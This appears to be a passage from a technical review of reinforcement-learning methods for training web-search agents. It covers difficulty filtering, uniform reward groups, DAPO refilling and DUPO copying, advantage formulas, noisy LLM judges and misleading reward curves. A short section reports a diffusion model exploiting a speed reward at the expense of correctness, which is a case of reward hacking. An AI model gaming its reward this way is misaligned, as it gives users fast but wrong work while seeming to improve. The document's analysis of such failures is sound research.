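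Asking about recent events doesn't guarantee that a question needs search. News of a major event can reach a model within days through later training updates, so the benchmark's developers excluded prominent events and kept obscure ones. Reviewers also looked for older pages that could replace the recent evidence, and discarded a question if they found substitutes for all of it. Three annotators from another group tried to solve each question, which was dropped if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes.

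That much human work is practical for a benchmark of 335 questions, but a training set needs thousands. Facts that are recent now may also be in the pretraining data of next year's model, so a developer who reuses the questions to train that model would have to test again whether it can answer them without searching.

Yoon and colleagues avoid the problem of dates by inventing facts. They take a real entity from a database, make up statements about it using pronounceable nonsense words, and write documents that contain those statements. They then add misleading documents that each get one condition wrong. No model could have learned the invented facts in training, so the agent has to retrieve them. The team can also use this material to check that the misleading documents alone don't give the answer away.

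Invented documents have to be in a closed collection, because a developer can't reasonably plant them across the open web. The agent therefore trains in a tidier environment than the live web it will later search. Yoon and colleagues still report that their model scored higher on BrowseComp, with live web access, than it did before training. This is encouraging, but they also trained on other search data, so the invented facts may not have caused the gain.

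Hiding names takes less effort but is less certain to work. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that masks key entities to prevent models from answering from memory alone. The developers still remove every question that can be answered without tools before they measure success rates over 8 samples. The BrowseComp scores without tools suggest that masking alone would not be enough.

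### No search needed, or only one

A question can require a search and still be very easy. A model can't have memorized the magnitude of a minor earthquake last week, but one query will find it. Finding the birthplace of a famous film's director takes two steps if you don't know the director, but a model may remember the answer. If it does, a closed-book filter removes the film question, while keeping the earthquake question. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, groups filters for remembered answers with filters for answers found in a single document under the heading "contamination and novelty gates", but the two need different tests.

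In *SAGE*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) found that questions written to require long searches often need only short ones. They asked a language model to write questions that would take between 3 and 7 searches, but only 18% of its first attempts were both correct and needed that many. For the questions that were too easy, a model compared the intended search with what an agent actually did. For 35% of these questions, one document contained several of the necessary facts, and for 21%, a single query retrieved documents that were supposed to require separate queries. Most of the other questions were so specific that they led straight to the answer.

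A test without tools would not reveal any of this. Xu and colleagues instead have a search agent attempt each question several times and record the smallest number of searches used in any correct attempt. ASearcher similarly excludes those of its public questions that are solved with at most one search turn.

Counting searches can't replace the closed-book filter, however, because an agent may search several times to confirm something it already remembers. Counting does help detect partial recall, which the closed-book filter misses. A model that remembers who wrote the hymn and when he died still can't name the tree-ring dataset from memory, so the hymn question passes the closed-book filter. With tools, the same model may need only one search, which would show that most of the intended research was unnecessary.

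*Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* removes questions that a model can answer from memory, then checks that entering the whole question into a search engine doesn't solve it. It also requires that a targeted query that doesn't mention the answer can recover each step of the reasoning. This requirement guards against questions that resist simple searches only because the evidence can't be found.

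## What happens when a group turns out uniform during training?

Filtering before training can't eliminate uniform groups. Even a question that the agent solves one time in eight produces a uniform group of 16 rollouts about 12% of the time. The developer can't tell that a group is uniform until the judge has scored its last rollout. By then the developer has already paid for the searches and can only decide what to do with the group's place in the batch.

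Suppose a batch has 64 groups, of which 40 turn out mixed and 24 uniform. The developer can respond in four ways:

1. Leave the 24 groups in the batch. They add nothing to the gradient, but they still count when the training program averages over 64 groups.
2. Drop the 24 groups and average over the 40 that remain.
3. Drop the 24 groups and run the agent on new questions until the batch again has 64 mixed groups, as DAPO does.
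4. Drop the 24 groups and fill their places with copies of groups from the remaining 40. WebSailor's method, Duplicating Sampling Policy Optimization (DUPO), does this.

The gradient points in the same direction whether the uniform groups are kept or dropped, but its size differs. If 24 of 64 groups are uniform, keeping them adds 24 zeros to the average, so the gradient is 40/64, or 62.5%, of the average over the mixed groups alone. This difference often matters little. DAPO and Rufus-Air both train with AdamW, which divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, so a steady shrinkage mostly cancels out. But if one batch has far fewer mixed groups than the batches before it, keeping the uniform groups produces a smaller update, which may even be desirable because an update based on few groups is less reliable.

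Neither option reduces noise. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of groups, so an average over 40 groups is about 26% noisier than one over 64. Reducing that error requires more mixed groups, which have to come from new rollouts.

### Refilling with new questions

In *DAPO*, the program draws a batch of questions, samples 16 responses to each, scores them, discards the uniform groups and puts the mixed ones in a buffer. It repeats this until the buffer reaches its target size. The model's weights don't change until then, so every group in the buffer comes from the same version of the model.

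The expected number of groups the program has to sample for each one it can use is the reciprocal of the chance that a group is mixed, with p and G as before:

groups sampled per mixed group = 1 / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

With a pass rate of 0.05 and groups of eight, about 34% of groups are mixed, so the program samples about 3 groups, or 24 rollouts, for each usable group.

The number of groups that must be sampled to refill a batch depends on the share of uniform groups across the whole question pool. In *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, Xu and Ding (2025) used GRPO with groups of eight to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. The share of rollouts in uniform groups rose from roughly 60% to over 80% during training. Refilling would have required sampling 2.5 groups for each usable one at the start and more than 5 by the end.

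Training curves can leave out this extra sampling. Xu and Ding point out that results with dynamic sampling are usually reported by learning steps, while the number of sampling steps can be several times higher. A method can therefore look faster per weight update while using many more rollouts.

Xu and Ding also give a formula for the cost of dynamic sampling, which is easy to confuse with the one above:

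expected rollouts = 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

If the program keeps sampling the same question until it has at least one success and one failure, it needs 1 + p/(1 − p) + (1 − p)/p rollouts on average, where p is the pass rate. The first rollout succeeds with probability p, and the program then needs another 1/(1 − p) rollouts on average to see a failure. The first rollout fails with probability 1 − p, and the program then needs another 1/p on average to see a success. For a pass rate of 0.1, the total is about 10 rollouts.

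DAPO's published loop instead samples a fixed group for a question, discards the group if it is uniform, and moves on to other questions. The table compares the two procedures.

| Pass rate p | Groups of 8 sampled per mixed group | Rollouts in those groups | Rollouts when repeating one question until it has both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 9.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 14.0 | 10.1 |
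| 0.05 | 2.97 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| 0.01 | 12.9 | 103.6 | 100.0 |

For hard questions, the two procedures need a similar number of rollouts, because most rollouts in both fail before one succeeds. Repeating a question until both results appear always ends with a single success among failures or a single failure among successes, whereas a fixed group can contain any mixture. If the reference answer is wrong and the agent can never match it, repeated sampling would never stop without a cap, while DAPO samples one group and moves on to another question.

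### Why waiting for new rollouts is slow

On the web, filling the batch takes longer than you would expect from the number of rollouts. In synchronous training, the program can't count the mixed groups and calculate how many more it needs until the slowest rollout in the batch has finished. It then has to wait for the slowest rollout in the second round too. In the example of 64 groups, the batch is only 24 groups short, but filling it takes a whole extra round.

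In Xu and Ding's simulation of an agent, most rollouts in a group finished in under 133 seconds, but the slowest took 508. A second round with a similar delay would add more than eight minutes to the training step, and most of the hardware would be idle for much of that time. These delays are simulated, but the web search delays described earlier follow the same pattern.

*DAPO* argues that refilling needn't slow training down, because when a few long responses determine how long a round takes, extra responses running alongside them add little time. This works only if the program starts the extra groups at the beginning instead of waiting for the first round to finish. A developer who expects 62.5% of groups to be mixed could start about 102 groups and expect about 64 usable ones from a single round. The argument is weaker for web agents, since extra rollouts compete for the same search servers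 and the share of mixed groups is only a guess.

Sampling in whole rounds also leaves a surplus of mixed groups. Two rounds of 64 groups at the same rate would produce 80 mixed groups for the 64 places in the batch, and DAPO's published loop doesn't specify what happens to the other 16. The program could save them for the next update, but they would then come from a slightly older version of the model.

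Refilling can be practical even when rollouts take a lot of computation. In two earlier stages of Rufus-Air's training, for general tool use and coding, Chang and colleagues dropped uniform groups and sampled extra questions to refill the batch. A coding rollout could take tens to hundreds of tool calls, and scoring it meant starting a sandbox and running a test suite. They mention no refilling in the search stage, where each step had 512 rollouts, and they don't explain the difference. The search stage would have had fewer uniform groups to replace because its difficulty filter was so strict and its judge awarded partial credit, which makes exactly equal rewards less common.

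The coding stage also produced groups that looked mixed only because of infrastructure failures. When many sandboxes run at once, some fail to start and some connections drop. If seven of eight rollouts succeed and the eighth gets a zero because its connection dropped, the group passes as mixed and the interrupted rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, although the agent may have done nothing wrong. Chang and colleagues tag such rollouts as aborted and remove them before computing advantages. Web agents need the same check, because a search server timeout can make a uniformly successful group look useful for training.

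### Refilling with copies

Li and colleagues designed DUPO to avoid the extra rounds. Once the pre-training filter has removed the easiest questions, each training step works as follows:

1. The agent runs 8 rollouts on every question in the batch.
2. The program computes the standard deviation of the rewards in each group and removes the groups where it is zero.
3. It picks groups at random from the mixed ones in the same batch and copies them until the batch is full again.
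4. It updates the model on the originals and the copies together.

A copy reuses rollouts that the agent has already produced, so it needs no new searches.

In DUPO, Li and colleagues remove a group when all eight rollouts fail, which is most likely on the hardest questions. They copy mixed groups at random, so a group with seven correct answers is as likely to be copied as a group with one. DUPO is commonly but wrongly described as duplicating the hardest questions, perhaps because the filter before training does make the question pool harder.

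Li and colleagues state that DUPO is about two to three times faster than DAPO's dynamic sampling, but they don't support the figure with running times, the share of uniform groups or a comparison run. The claim is still plausible for a synchronous system. DUPO always needs one round of sampling, while DAPO, if it samples in full rounds, needs about two when between half and nearly all of the groups are mixed, and about three when between a third and a half are mixed. The time spent updating the weights would reduce the overall speedup, as would starting extra groups at the beginning of each DAPO step.

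But a faster step doesn't mean the agent learns faster by the same factor. In the example, DAPO takes two rounds to collect 80 different mixed groups, then makes one update from 64 of them and has 16 left over. In the same two rounds, DUPO makes two updates from 40 different mixed groups each, so it uses all 80. DUPO's steps are twice as fast, but it uses only 25% more groups in the same time.

A program that drops uniform groups without making copies would also complete two updates from 80 groups in that time. The speedup comes from not waiting for new questions, and the copies don't add to it.

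### What the copies add

Copying fills the 24 empty places, but some groups then appear in the batch more often than others. If the program draws the 24 copies at random with replacement, about 22 of the 40 groups will appear once, 13 twice and 5 three or more times.

An average with unequal weights is noisier than one with equal weights. A standard formula converts it to an equivalent number of equally weighted groups:

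equivalent number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

A group's weight is the number of times it appears. The number of extra copies per group has a mean of 24/40, or 0.6, and a variance of 0.585, so the weight has a mean of 1.6 and an average square of 1.6² + 0.585, or 3.145. Over 40 groups, the squared weights add up to about 126. The weights themselves add up to 64, and 64² divided by 126 is about 33.

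The average over the refilled batch is therefore as precise as an average over about 33 equally weighted groups, compared with 40 if the program makes no copies. Copying restores the batch's size, but it adds no information and makes the average about 11% noisier. These figures assume that the program draws copies with replacement, which Li and colleagues don't specify. Without replacement, 24 groups appear twice and 16 appear once, and the equivalent number is about 37. Both calculations also treat all mixed groups as equally informative. Some are more informative than others, but random copying doesn't favor them.

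| Response to 24 uniform groups out of 64 | Different mixed groups | Equivalent number of equally weighted groups | Expected gradient, relative to the average over mixed groups | Rounds of rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 40 | 40 | 62.5% | 1 |
| Drop them | 40 | 40 | 100% | 1 |
| Refill with new questions, in full rounds | 64 | 64 | 100% | 2 |
| Refill with copies | 40 | About 33 | 100% | 1 |

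Copying makes the gradient 1.6 times larger on average than leaving the uniform groups in. Multiplying the gradient by 1.6 would produce the same increase and give all 40 groups the same influence, whereas copying gives a few randomly chosen groups two or three times the influence of the others. If the only goal is to restore the size of the gradient, multiplying does it with less noise.

Unlike rescaling, copying a group can make the model train on it in two separate updates, which could help. WebSailor's batch size is 128, and the program splits each batch into mini-batches of 32, which normally means four weight updates per batch. If a group and its copy fall in the same mini-batch, the group counts twice in one update. But if the program shuffles the batch, they will fall in different mini-batches about three quarters of the time, and the model will train on the group again after its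 weights have changed. This is closer to a second pass over part of the data. It may get a little more learning out of rollouts that take a lot of compute, but it also gives the model more chances to overfit to a few of them. The training objective limits how far repeated updates can change the probability of a piece of text, but Li and colleagues don't test whether the repetition helps or hurts.

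Copying groups also keeps the mini-batches full. A batch of 128 groups divides evenly into four mini-batches of 32, while a batch of 80 would fill two and leave a third half full. Copying is most useful for this purpose, and Li and colleagues present it as an alternative to padding the batch.

### Training without rounds

The main reason for copying is to avoid another round of rollouts. ASearcher's training system has no rounds, so this reason largely disappears.

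In ASearcher, Gao and colleagues run rollouts independently of one another and of the weight updates. A training step starts as soon as enough rollouts have finished to form a batch. The batch size is 64 for the largest agent and 128 for the smaller ones. The longest rollouts produced up to a hundred times as many tokens as the short ones. A long rollout keeps running while the model trains on others, and the model may change several times before the rollout finishes.

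They also drop uniform groups, which they call dynamic filtering. In a continuous system, the next mixed group to finish can replace a dropped one. The rollouts in the uniform group are still wasted, but the system doesn't have to start a new round and wait for its slowest member. If 62.5% of groups are mixed, the system needs 1.6 groups for every usable one, so filling a batch takes about 1.6 times as long as it would if every group were mixed. The synchronous version of DAPO would take twice as long. With the extra time, the asynchronous system gets 64 different groups per update, which is far more useful than a batch equivalent to 33.

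Gao and colleagues don't specify whether they count the rollouts in a batch before or after removing uniform groups. If they count them before, some updates use fewer groups than planned. Even then, the next batch is already being assembled, so filling the gap with copies would save little time.

In asynchronous training, a long rollout may begin with one version of the model and end with another, so the model learns partly from choices it might no longer make. GRPO's objective compares the probability of each piece of text under the old and new versions and limits the size of the change, but this correction gets less reliable as the versions differ more. A slow rollout also still delays its own group, because the program can't compute the group's average until every rollout in it has a reward.

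Xu and Ding avoid that delay by not using groups. Their method keeps a running estimate of each question's pass rate and compares every new rollout with that estimate. If the estimate is 0.1, a success has an advantage of 0.9 and a failure −0.1, before the program normalizes these values across the batch. A single rollout is enough to learn from, so there are no uniform groups to replace. The method needs a reasonable starting estimate, which they get from 8 rollouts per question before training.

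In their simulation of an agent with uneven delays, collecting 24 rollouts this way took 112 seconds. Collecting three groups of eight took 486 seconds, even when the program started six groups and used the three that finished first. The faster method started 48 rollouts and kept the first 24 to finish, so it left out the slow ones. A web agent trained that way could lose many of its longest searches, including successful ones. The training experiments used mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, so the advantage for web agents remains untested.

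Xu and Ding also use the running estimates to choose training questions, in proportion to √(v(1 − v)) + 0.05, where v is the estimated pass rate. They are about 3.7 times as likely to choose a question with a pass rate of 0.5 as one with a pass rate of 0.01. DAPO and DUPO discard uniform groups after the agent has attempted the questions, whereas this rule makes such groups less likely before the agent starts searching. The constant 0.05 gives every question some chance of being chosen, so a question that was once too hard can return when the agent improves.

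### What WebSailor's laboratory did next

*WebSailor-V2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory as WebSailor, leaves out dynamic sampling "for the sake of efficiency" and uses larger batches and groups instead. This means it drops copying as well as refilling, because the original WebSailor team had described DUPO, its copying method, as a form of dynamic sampling. The published training objective confirms this. DAPO and DUPO both require a group to contain at least one correct and one incorrect answer, but WebSailor-V2's objective has no such condition, so uniform groups stay in the batch with zero advantages.

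Larger groups reduce the waste without a replacement step. Suppose a developer runs 1,024 rollouts per training step on questions with a pass rate of 0.1. With 128 groups of 8, about 73 groups are mixed, containing 583 rollouts. With 64 groups of 16, about 52 are mixed, containing 834 rollouts. More rollouts contribute to the gradient with the larger groups, but they come from fewer questions.

The gain is smaller than it looks from those figures. The agent produces about 102 correct answers in either case, and nearly all of them are in mixed groups, because a group of uniform failures contains no correct answers. Larger groups mainly add failures to compare with the same number of successes. This improves the estimate of the question's average reward but doesn't give the agent more examples of successful searches.

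The published settings don't show how much larger the batches became. Li and colleagues list a batch size of 128 for both WebSailor-V2 and the original, but they don't give a group size for WebSailor-V2. The two batch sizes may also count different things, such as questions and rollouts. WebSailor-V2 also has a different base model, new training questions and a context four times as long, so we can't tell from its higher scores whether dropping DUPO helped.

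The same team also adjusts the training set while the agent learns. *WebSailor-V2* describes this only in outline, but the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on a related agent from the same laboratory, gives the procedure:

1. The developers start with a large collection of questions and have the fine-tuned model attempt each one several times. They remove the questions it always solves or never solves, which leaves an active training set.
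2. During reinforcement learning, they monitor the latest rollouts to find questions that have become too easy.
3. Meanwhile, a separate process takes newer versions of the model and tests them on the whole original collection. It puts questions that have become moderately difficult into a reserve.
4. After a certain number of steps, or when the reward stops rising, the developers remove the mastered questions from the active set and add questions from the reserve.

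This keeps the difficulty estimates up to date. A question that the agent never solved at the start can enter training once a later version begins to solve it. The program may also remove a question too early, since an agent with a pass rate of 0.8 will solve it in all 8 attempts about 17% of the time. A later test can bring the question back because the original collection still contains it.

Renewing the pool makes uniform groups less common over the following steps, and the testing never interrupts training, but renewal doesn't replace the uniform groups that still appear. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* describes no copying or refilling within a batch, and its training objective, like WebSailor-V2's, doesn't require groups to be mixed, so a uniform group still wastes its place in the batch.

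The testing still takes a lot of compute. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* doesn't give the size of the collection or the number of attempts per question, but Rufus-Air's difficulty test took about 220,000 rollouts, which gives a sense of the scale. Repeating a test of that size three times during training would take another 660,000. A developer could reduce this number by testing a random sample of the collection each time, or by relying on the rollouts that training already produces. But training rollouts only cover questions in the active set, so they can't show when a question outside it has become solvable.

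## How does filtering change the reward the agent learns from?

A difficulty filter doesn't change the reward formula, but it determines which questions contribute to the sum of advantages that the agent learns from in each batch. The advantage formula determines how much each question contributes, and some contribute far more than others.

### How much a question counts

One way to measure a question's weight is to add up the absolute values of the advantages in its group. If rewards are 0 or 1 and a share p of the group's G rollouts succeed, the group has Gp successes and G(1 − p) failures.

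If the training program only subtracts the group's mean, each success has an advantage of 1 − p and each failure has −p. The total size is:

Gp × (1 − p) + G(1 − p) × p = 2Gp(1 − p)

The usual formula also divides by the standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)) for such a group. The total then becomes:

2Gp(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = 2G√(p(1 − p))

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Total with division | Total with the mean subtracted only |
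|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 5.3 | 1.75 |
| 2 or 6 | 6.9 | 3 |
| 3 or 5 | 7.7 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |

Under both formulas, a question has the most weight when half its rollouts succeed. A group with one success has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group when the formula divides by the standard deviation, and 44% when it only subtracts the mean. Dividing therefore gives very hard and very easy questions relatively more weight.

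Both formulas give a group with 2 correct rollouts the same weight as a group with 6, so neither favors hard questions over easy ones. A difficulty band that only keeps questions with a success rate below some limit under one half does favor hard questions, because it removes the easier ones.

The band also changes which rollouts get the largest advantages. If 1 of 8 rollouts succeeds, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If 7 succeed, the one failure gets −2.65 and each success gets +0.38. An agent trained on hard questions therefore gets its strongest signals from rare successes, and seldom gets a strong correction for a mistake on a question it can usually answer.

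A filter that appears only to remove questions with little training signal can also favor harder ones, as in an earlier stage of Rufus-Air's training, on mathematics, science and puzzles. Chang and colleagues sampled 16 responses per question and kept groups whose average reward was above 0 and no higher than 0.8. They describe the gradient from groups above that limit as negligible, but the size of the advantages doesn't support this. When advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, their absolute values sum to 12.5 in a group with 13 of 16 correct, which the rule drops, and to only 7.7 in a group with 1 of 16 correct, which it keeps.

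The choice of advantage formula also affects how questions within a band are weighted. Rufus-Air's search stage keeps questions with 1 to 3 correct rollouts out of 8. If two of these questions have true pass rates of 0.125 and 0.375, the harder one gets 63% of the easier one's weight with division and 47% without, averaged over many training groups of 16, including the uniform ones. The search stage doesn't divide, so although its filter selects hard questions, the hardest of them get less than half the weight of the easiest.

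These totals assume that every rollout counts equally, however long it is. That holds for Rufus-Air's search stage, which averages over the text of each rollout. Chang and colleagues kept this averaging because rollouts were 30,000 to 100,000 tokens long, and the longest would otherwise have dominated the update. WebSailor gives equal weight to every token the model writes, so longer rollouts count more. If 1 rollout in 8 succeeds and each failure has twice as many model-written tokens as the success, the total push away from the failures is twice the push toward the success.

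Failed searches tend to be long. On BrowseComp, Rufus-Air's search agent made tool calls in an average of 92 turns when its answer was wrong and about 43 when it was right.

### Does dropping uniform groups favor failures?

Dropping uniform groups during training appears to change the advantages as well. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, analyze what DAPO's dynamic sampling does to the average advantage of correct and wrong responses to one question. If p is now the question's true pass rate, dropping uniform groups multiplies the two averages by these factors:

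correct responses: 1 / (1 − p^(G−1))

wrong responses: 1 / (1 − (1 − p)^(G−1))

For a pass rate of 0.1 and groups of eight, the factors are about 1.00 and 1.92. Gan and colleagues conclude that on hard questions the model learns to avoid its wrong responses, when it should build on its rare correct ones.

The factors are right, but I don't think the conclusion follows. At this pass rate, about 48% of wrong responses come from groups where every response failed, so their advantages are zero. Removing them nearly doubles the average size of a wrong response's advantage, but it doesn't change the advantage of any response in the remaining groups. The advantages in each group still sum to zero, so the total push toward correct responses still equals the total push away from wrong ones, provided that a response's length doesn't affect its weight.

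Gan and colleagues propose changing the balance by doubling the advantage of each correct response when fewer than half the responses in a group are correct. In a group with 1 success in 8, the success then gets an advantage of +5.29, while the failures' advantages still sum to −2.65. The absolute values add up to about 7.9, almost the same as in an evenly split group.

They tested this on mathematics with groups of 16. Compared with DAPO, the average score over seven benchmarks rose from 34.6% to 39.6% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 41.5% to 46.9% for one with 8 billion. For both models, multiplying by 2.5 gave smaller gains than doubling. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which may inflate them all. Still, the gains suggest that giving rare successes more weight can help when a rule checks the answers.

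### Rare successes and a noisy judge

By contrast, Chang and colleagues gave rare successes less weight when training Rufus-Air's search agent. They stopped dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards because the rewards came from an LLM judge, which awards partial credit and sometimes gives the same answer different scores.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference between rewards. Suppose k rollouts in a group of G get a higher reward than the others, and the gap between the two rewards is Δ. Using the sample standard deviation, as Chang and colleagues do, each of the k rollouts has an advantage of:

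√((G − k)(G − 1) / (kG))

The gap Δ cancels out, so a lone success in a group of 16 would still get +3.75 if the gap were only 0.1.

For example, suppose all 16 rollouts give the same partly correct list, but the judge is inconsistent and scores 15 of them at 0.3 and the other at 0.4. If the program subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the higher-scored rollout gets +3.75 and the others get −0.25 each, the same values as if one rollout had found the right answer and the rest had failed. If the program only subtracts the mean, the higher-scored rollout gets +0.09, whereas a lone success would get +0.94.

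The difficulty filter makes this problem more important because it keeps questions on which successes are rare. A question with a true pass rate of 1 in 8 will produce exactly one success in about 27% of its groups of 16 rollouts, and none in another 12%. In the groups with no successes, the rollouts' rewards may differ only by a small amount of partial credit.

Chang and colleagues tested their choice with two training runs that differed only in whether the program divided by the standard deviation. The score on held-out questions rose from 55.8% to 64.8% without division and from 49.7% to 58.7% with it, and the run without division was ahead in every comparison. With division, the randomness of the model's text choices also grew faster, with no corresponding gain in the held-out score.

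This is evidence for leaving out the division, but the explanation that the division amplifies noise is less certain. Both runs gained 9 points, so the gap was 6.1 points at both the start and end of the reported scores. If the division had kept amplifying noise throughout training, you might expect the gap to grow.

Chance may also have contributed. There was one run of each kind, and the search agent's held-out set has 200 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 3.5 points if the agent attempts each question once. The repeated lead is reassuring, but all the comparisons come from the same two runs, so they aren't independent.

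Leaving out the division stops small scoring errors from becoming large advantages, but it also reduces the weight of questions with few successes, even when the judge is perfect. The experiment can't separate these two effects. Repeating it with an error-free judge would leave only the second effect.

Gan and colleagues improved their results by increasing the weight of rare successes, while Chang and colleagues improved theirs with a formula that reduces it. The difference in graders may explain this. A lone success is probably real when a rule checks a mathematics answer, so it makes sense to learn a lot from it, but a lone high score is more likely to be an error when an LLM judge gives partial credit to a web agent. Neither team tested both methods with both kinds of grader, so this explanation is a guess. Rufus-Air's result is more relevant to a web agent with a noisy judge.

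### When format decides which groups to keep

A small secondary reward can cause the same problem as a noisy judge. Li and colleagues give two tests for which groups to keep when training WebSailor. They describe removing groups whose rewards have a standard deviation of zero, while their training objective requires some but not all of a group's answers to be correct. They treat the tests as equivalent, but format supplies 10% of the reward, so a group whose answers are all correct or all wrong can still pass the first test if its format scores differ.

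In the earlier example of 8 wrong answers, one of them badly formatted, the first test keeps the group, so the badly formatted rollout gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. The second test drops the group because it contains no correct answer.

Under the first test, giving format a small share of the reward does not reduce its effect on the advantages. They are exactly the same as in a group of seven correct answers and one wrong one, because the division cancels the size of the gap. If the program only subtracted the mean, the badly formatted rollout would get −0.09, while a single wrong answer among seven correct ones would get −0.79. The gap in format would then count for one ninth as much as the gap in answers, which matches their shares in the reward formula.

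In a group that contains both correct and wrong answers, format has a modest effect even when advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four rollouts are correct and four are wrong, and one of the wrong ones breaks the format. The correctly formatted wrong answers get an advantage of about −0.94, and the badly formatted one gets −1.16. Format becomes a problem only when all the answers are equally right or equally wrong, because it is then the only difference between their rewards.

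Even occasional format errors can affect many groups. If 2% of rollouts break the format independently of one another, about 15% of groups with eight wrong answers will contain at least one format error and pass the first test. WebSailor's copying step can then duplicate these groups to fill the places of others. The copies would teach the agent to follow the format, which is useful, but they would take places meant for questions that could teach it to search. The effect is probably greatest early in training, when the agent fails every attempt at more of the hard questions and breaks the format more often. Li and colleagues first fine-tune the model on correctly formatted examples, which should make such errors less common.

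A secondary reward can do more harm if the agent can improve it by giving worse answers. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion language models, which can write several tokens in one pass, on mathematics and code. They rewarded correct answers and speed, measured as tokens per pass. When every answer in a group is wrong, only speed can earn a reward, and they warn that the model then often exploits the speed reward at the expense of correctness.

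Their filter therefore keeps a group only if it has at least one correct answer and enough variation in speed. Unlike WebSailor's second test, it can keep a group in which every answer is correct. This makes sense when the secondary reward is for efficiency, because the model can still learn to reach correct answers faster. From a group in which every answer is wrong, it could only learn to fail faster, and a web agent rewarded for using fewer searches would have the same problem.

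Hu and colleagues report that training without the filter improved more slowly and eventually collapsed. They removed both conditions together, so the result doesn't show how much the requirement for a correct answer contributed.

Rufus-Air's reward avoids part of the problem because it multiplies the judge's score by a formatting factor, whereas WebSailor adds a formatting term. Malformed tool calls reduce the score in proportion to their share of all calls, by at most half. A score of zero stays at zero however many calls are malformed, so bad formatting can't create a difference in reward between completely wrong answers.

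However, Rufus-Air also subtracts 0.1 when a rollout uses up its budget without giving a final answer. If 15 rollouts give wrong answers worth zero and one gives no answer, the group has two different rewards. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would give the unfinished rollout an advantage of −3.75, strongly training the agent to answer even when the answer is wrong. Rufus-Air only subtracts the mean, so the unfinished rollout gets about −0.09.

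The simplest safeguard is to check only whether a group's answers are all correct or all wrong, even when the reward has other parts. In their version of DAPO, Gan and colleagues penalize overlong responses but ignore that penalty when deciding which groups to drop. This check is harder with a judge that gives partial credit, because the developer has to choose the score at which an answer counts as correct.

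### Why the training curve can mislead

During training, developers usually plot the average reward of each batch. If the program drops uniform groups before calculating that average, the curve doesn't show how often the agent succeeds. For a question with true pass rate p, the average share of correct rollouts in the groups that remain is:

(p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

The numerator leaves out successes from groups in which every rollout was correct, and the denominator is the chance that a group is mixed.

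| True pass rate | Average success in the groups kept, G = 8 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12.9% |
| 10% | 17.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 82.4% |
| 99% | 87.1% |

Each mixed group of eight attempts has at least one success and one failure, so the average reward in the groups kept must be between 12.5% and 87.5%. An agent's pass rate can rise from 1% to 10% while this average rises by less than 5 percentage points.

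When questions differ in difficulty, the curve can stay completely flat while the agent improves. Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, and the agent learns to solve them in that order.

| Stage | Pass rate on easy, medium and hard questions | Success over all questions | Average success in the groups kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50%, 0%, 0% | 16.7% | 50% |
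| Middle | 100%, 50%, 0% | 50% | 50% |
| End | 100%, 100%, 50% | 83.3% | 50% |

At each stage, only one type of question produces mixed groups (groups with both successes and failures), and the agent solves those questions half the time. The reward curve for the filtered batch therefore stays flat, even though the agent's overall success rate has increased fivefold. Refilling the batch with new questions, as DAPO does, won't change this, because the program keeps sampling until it has enough mixed groups.

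The curve can even fall while the agent improves. If half the questions have a pass rate of 80% and the agent never solves the other half, its overall success rate is 40% and the average in the kept groups is 76%. If training raises those pass rates to 100% and 20%, the overall success rate rises to 60%, but the average in the kept groups falls to 24%. A developer who looked only at the curve might stop a successful run.

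Filtering before training can also have the opposite effect, making the agent appear to improve before it has learned anything. In the earlier pool of 1,000 questions with a pass rate of 0.25 and 4,000 with 0.5, the questions that Rufus-Air's rule selects have an average test score of about 29% but a true average pass rate of about 41%. If the developer compares the test scores with the first training batch, which is run before any update, the agent will seem to have gained about 12 percentage points.

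Secondary rewards, such as one for correct formatting, can also raise the reward curve without any improvement in the answers. In WebSailor's formula, an increase in correctly formatted rollouts from 60% to 100% adds 0.04 to the average reward. The share of correct answers would have to rise by more than 4 percentage points to add the same amount.

To avoid these errors, developers can record the share of correct answers over all rollouts before dropping any groups, and count uniformly correct and uniformly wrong groups separately. Fewer uniformly wrong groups and more uniformly correct ones are signs of progress that don't show up in the average of the mixed groups. Developers who change the questions during training, as the Tongyi DeepResearch team does, also need a fixed set of held-out questions.

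Chang and colleagues' held-out questions provide such a check for Rufus-Air's search agent, and the pass rate on them rose along with the training reward. The held-out scores aren't directly comparable with the training rewards, though. The lowest held-out score reported for their preferred formula was 55.8%, while they selected only training questions with a pass rate of at most 37.5%. The held-out questions were therefore probably easier on average, so the score is a weaker measure of how well the agent learned to solve the hard ones.

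## What is lost, and what slips through, when unsolved questions are discarded?

Most of the filters described so far drop a question if no attempt solves it. This makes sense when the question is faulty, because better searching wouldn't earn the reward. But a sound question that is too hard now may become useful later in training. Both kinds produce only zero rewards, so a developer can't tell from the rewards alone which questions to discard.

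### Why a question goes unsolved

Some questions that an agent cannot answer before training become answerable later. Gao and colleagues report that after reinforcement learning, their 32-billion-parameter agent answered 75% of xbench-DeepSearch questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, 24 percentage points more than before. The agent had not trained on these test questions, and many would have looked unsolvable if a developer had tested the agent on them before training.

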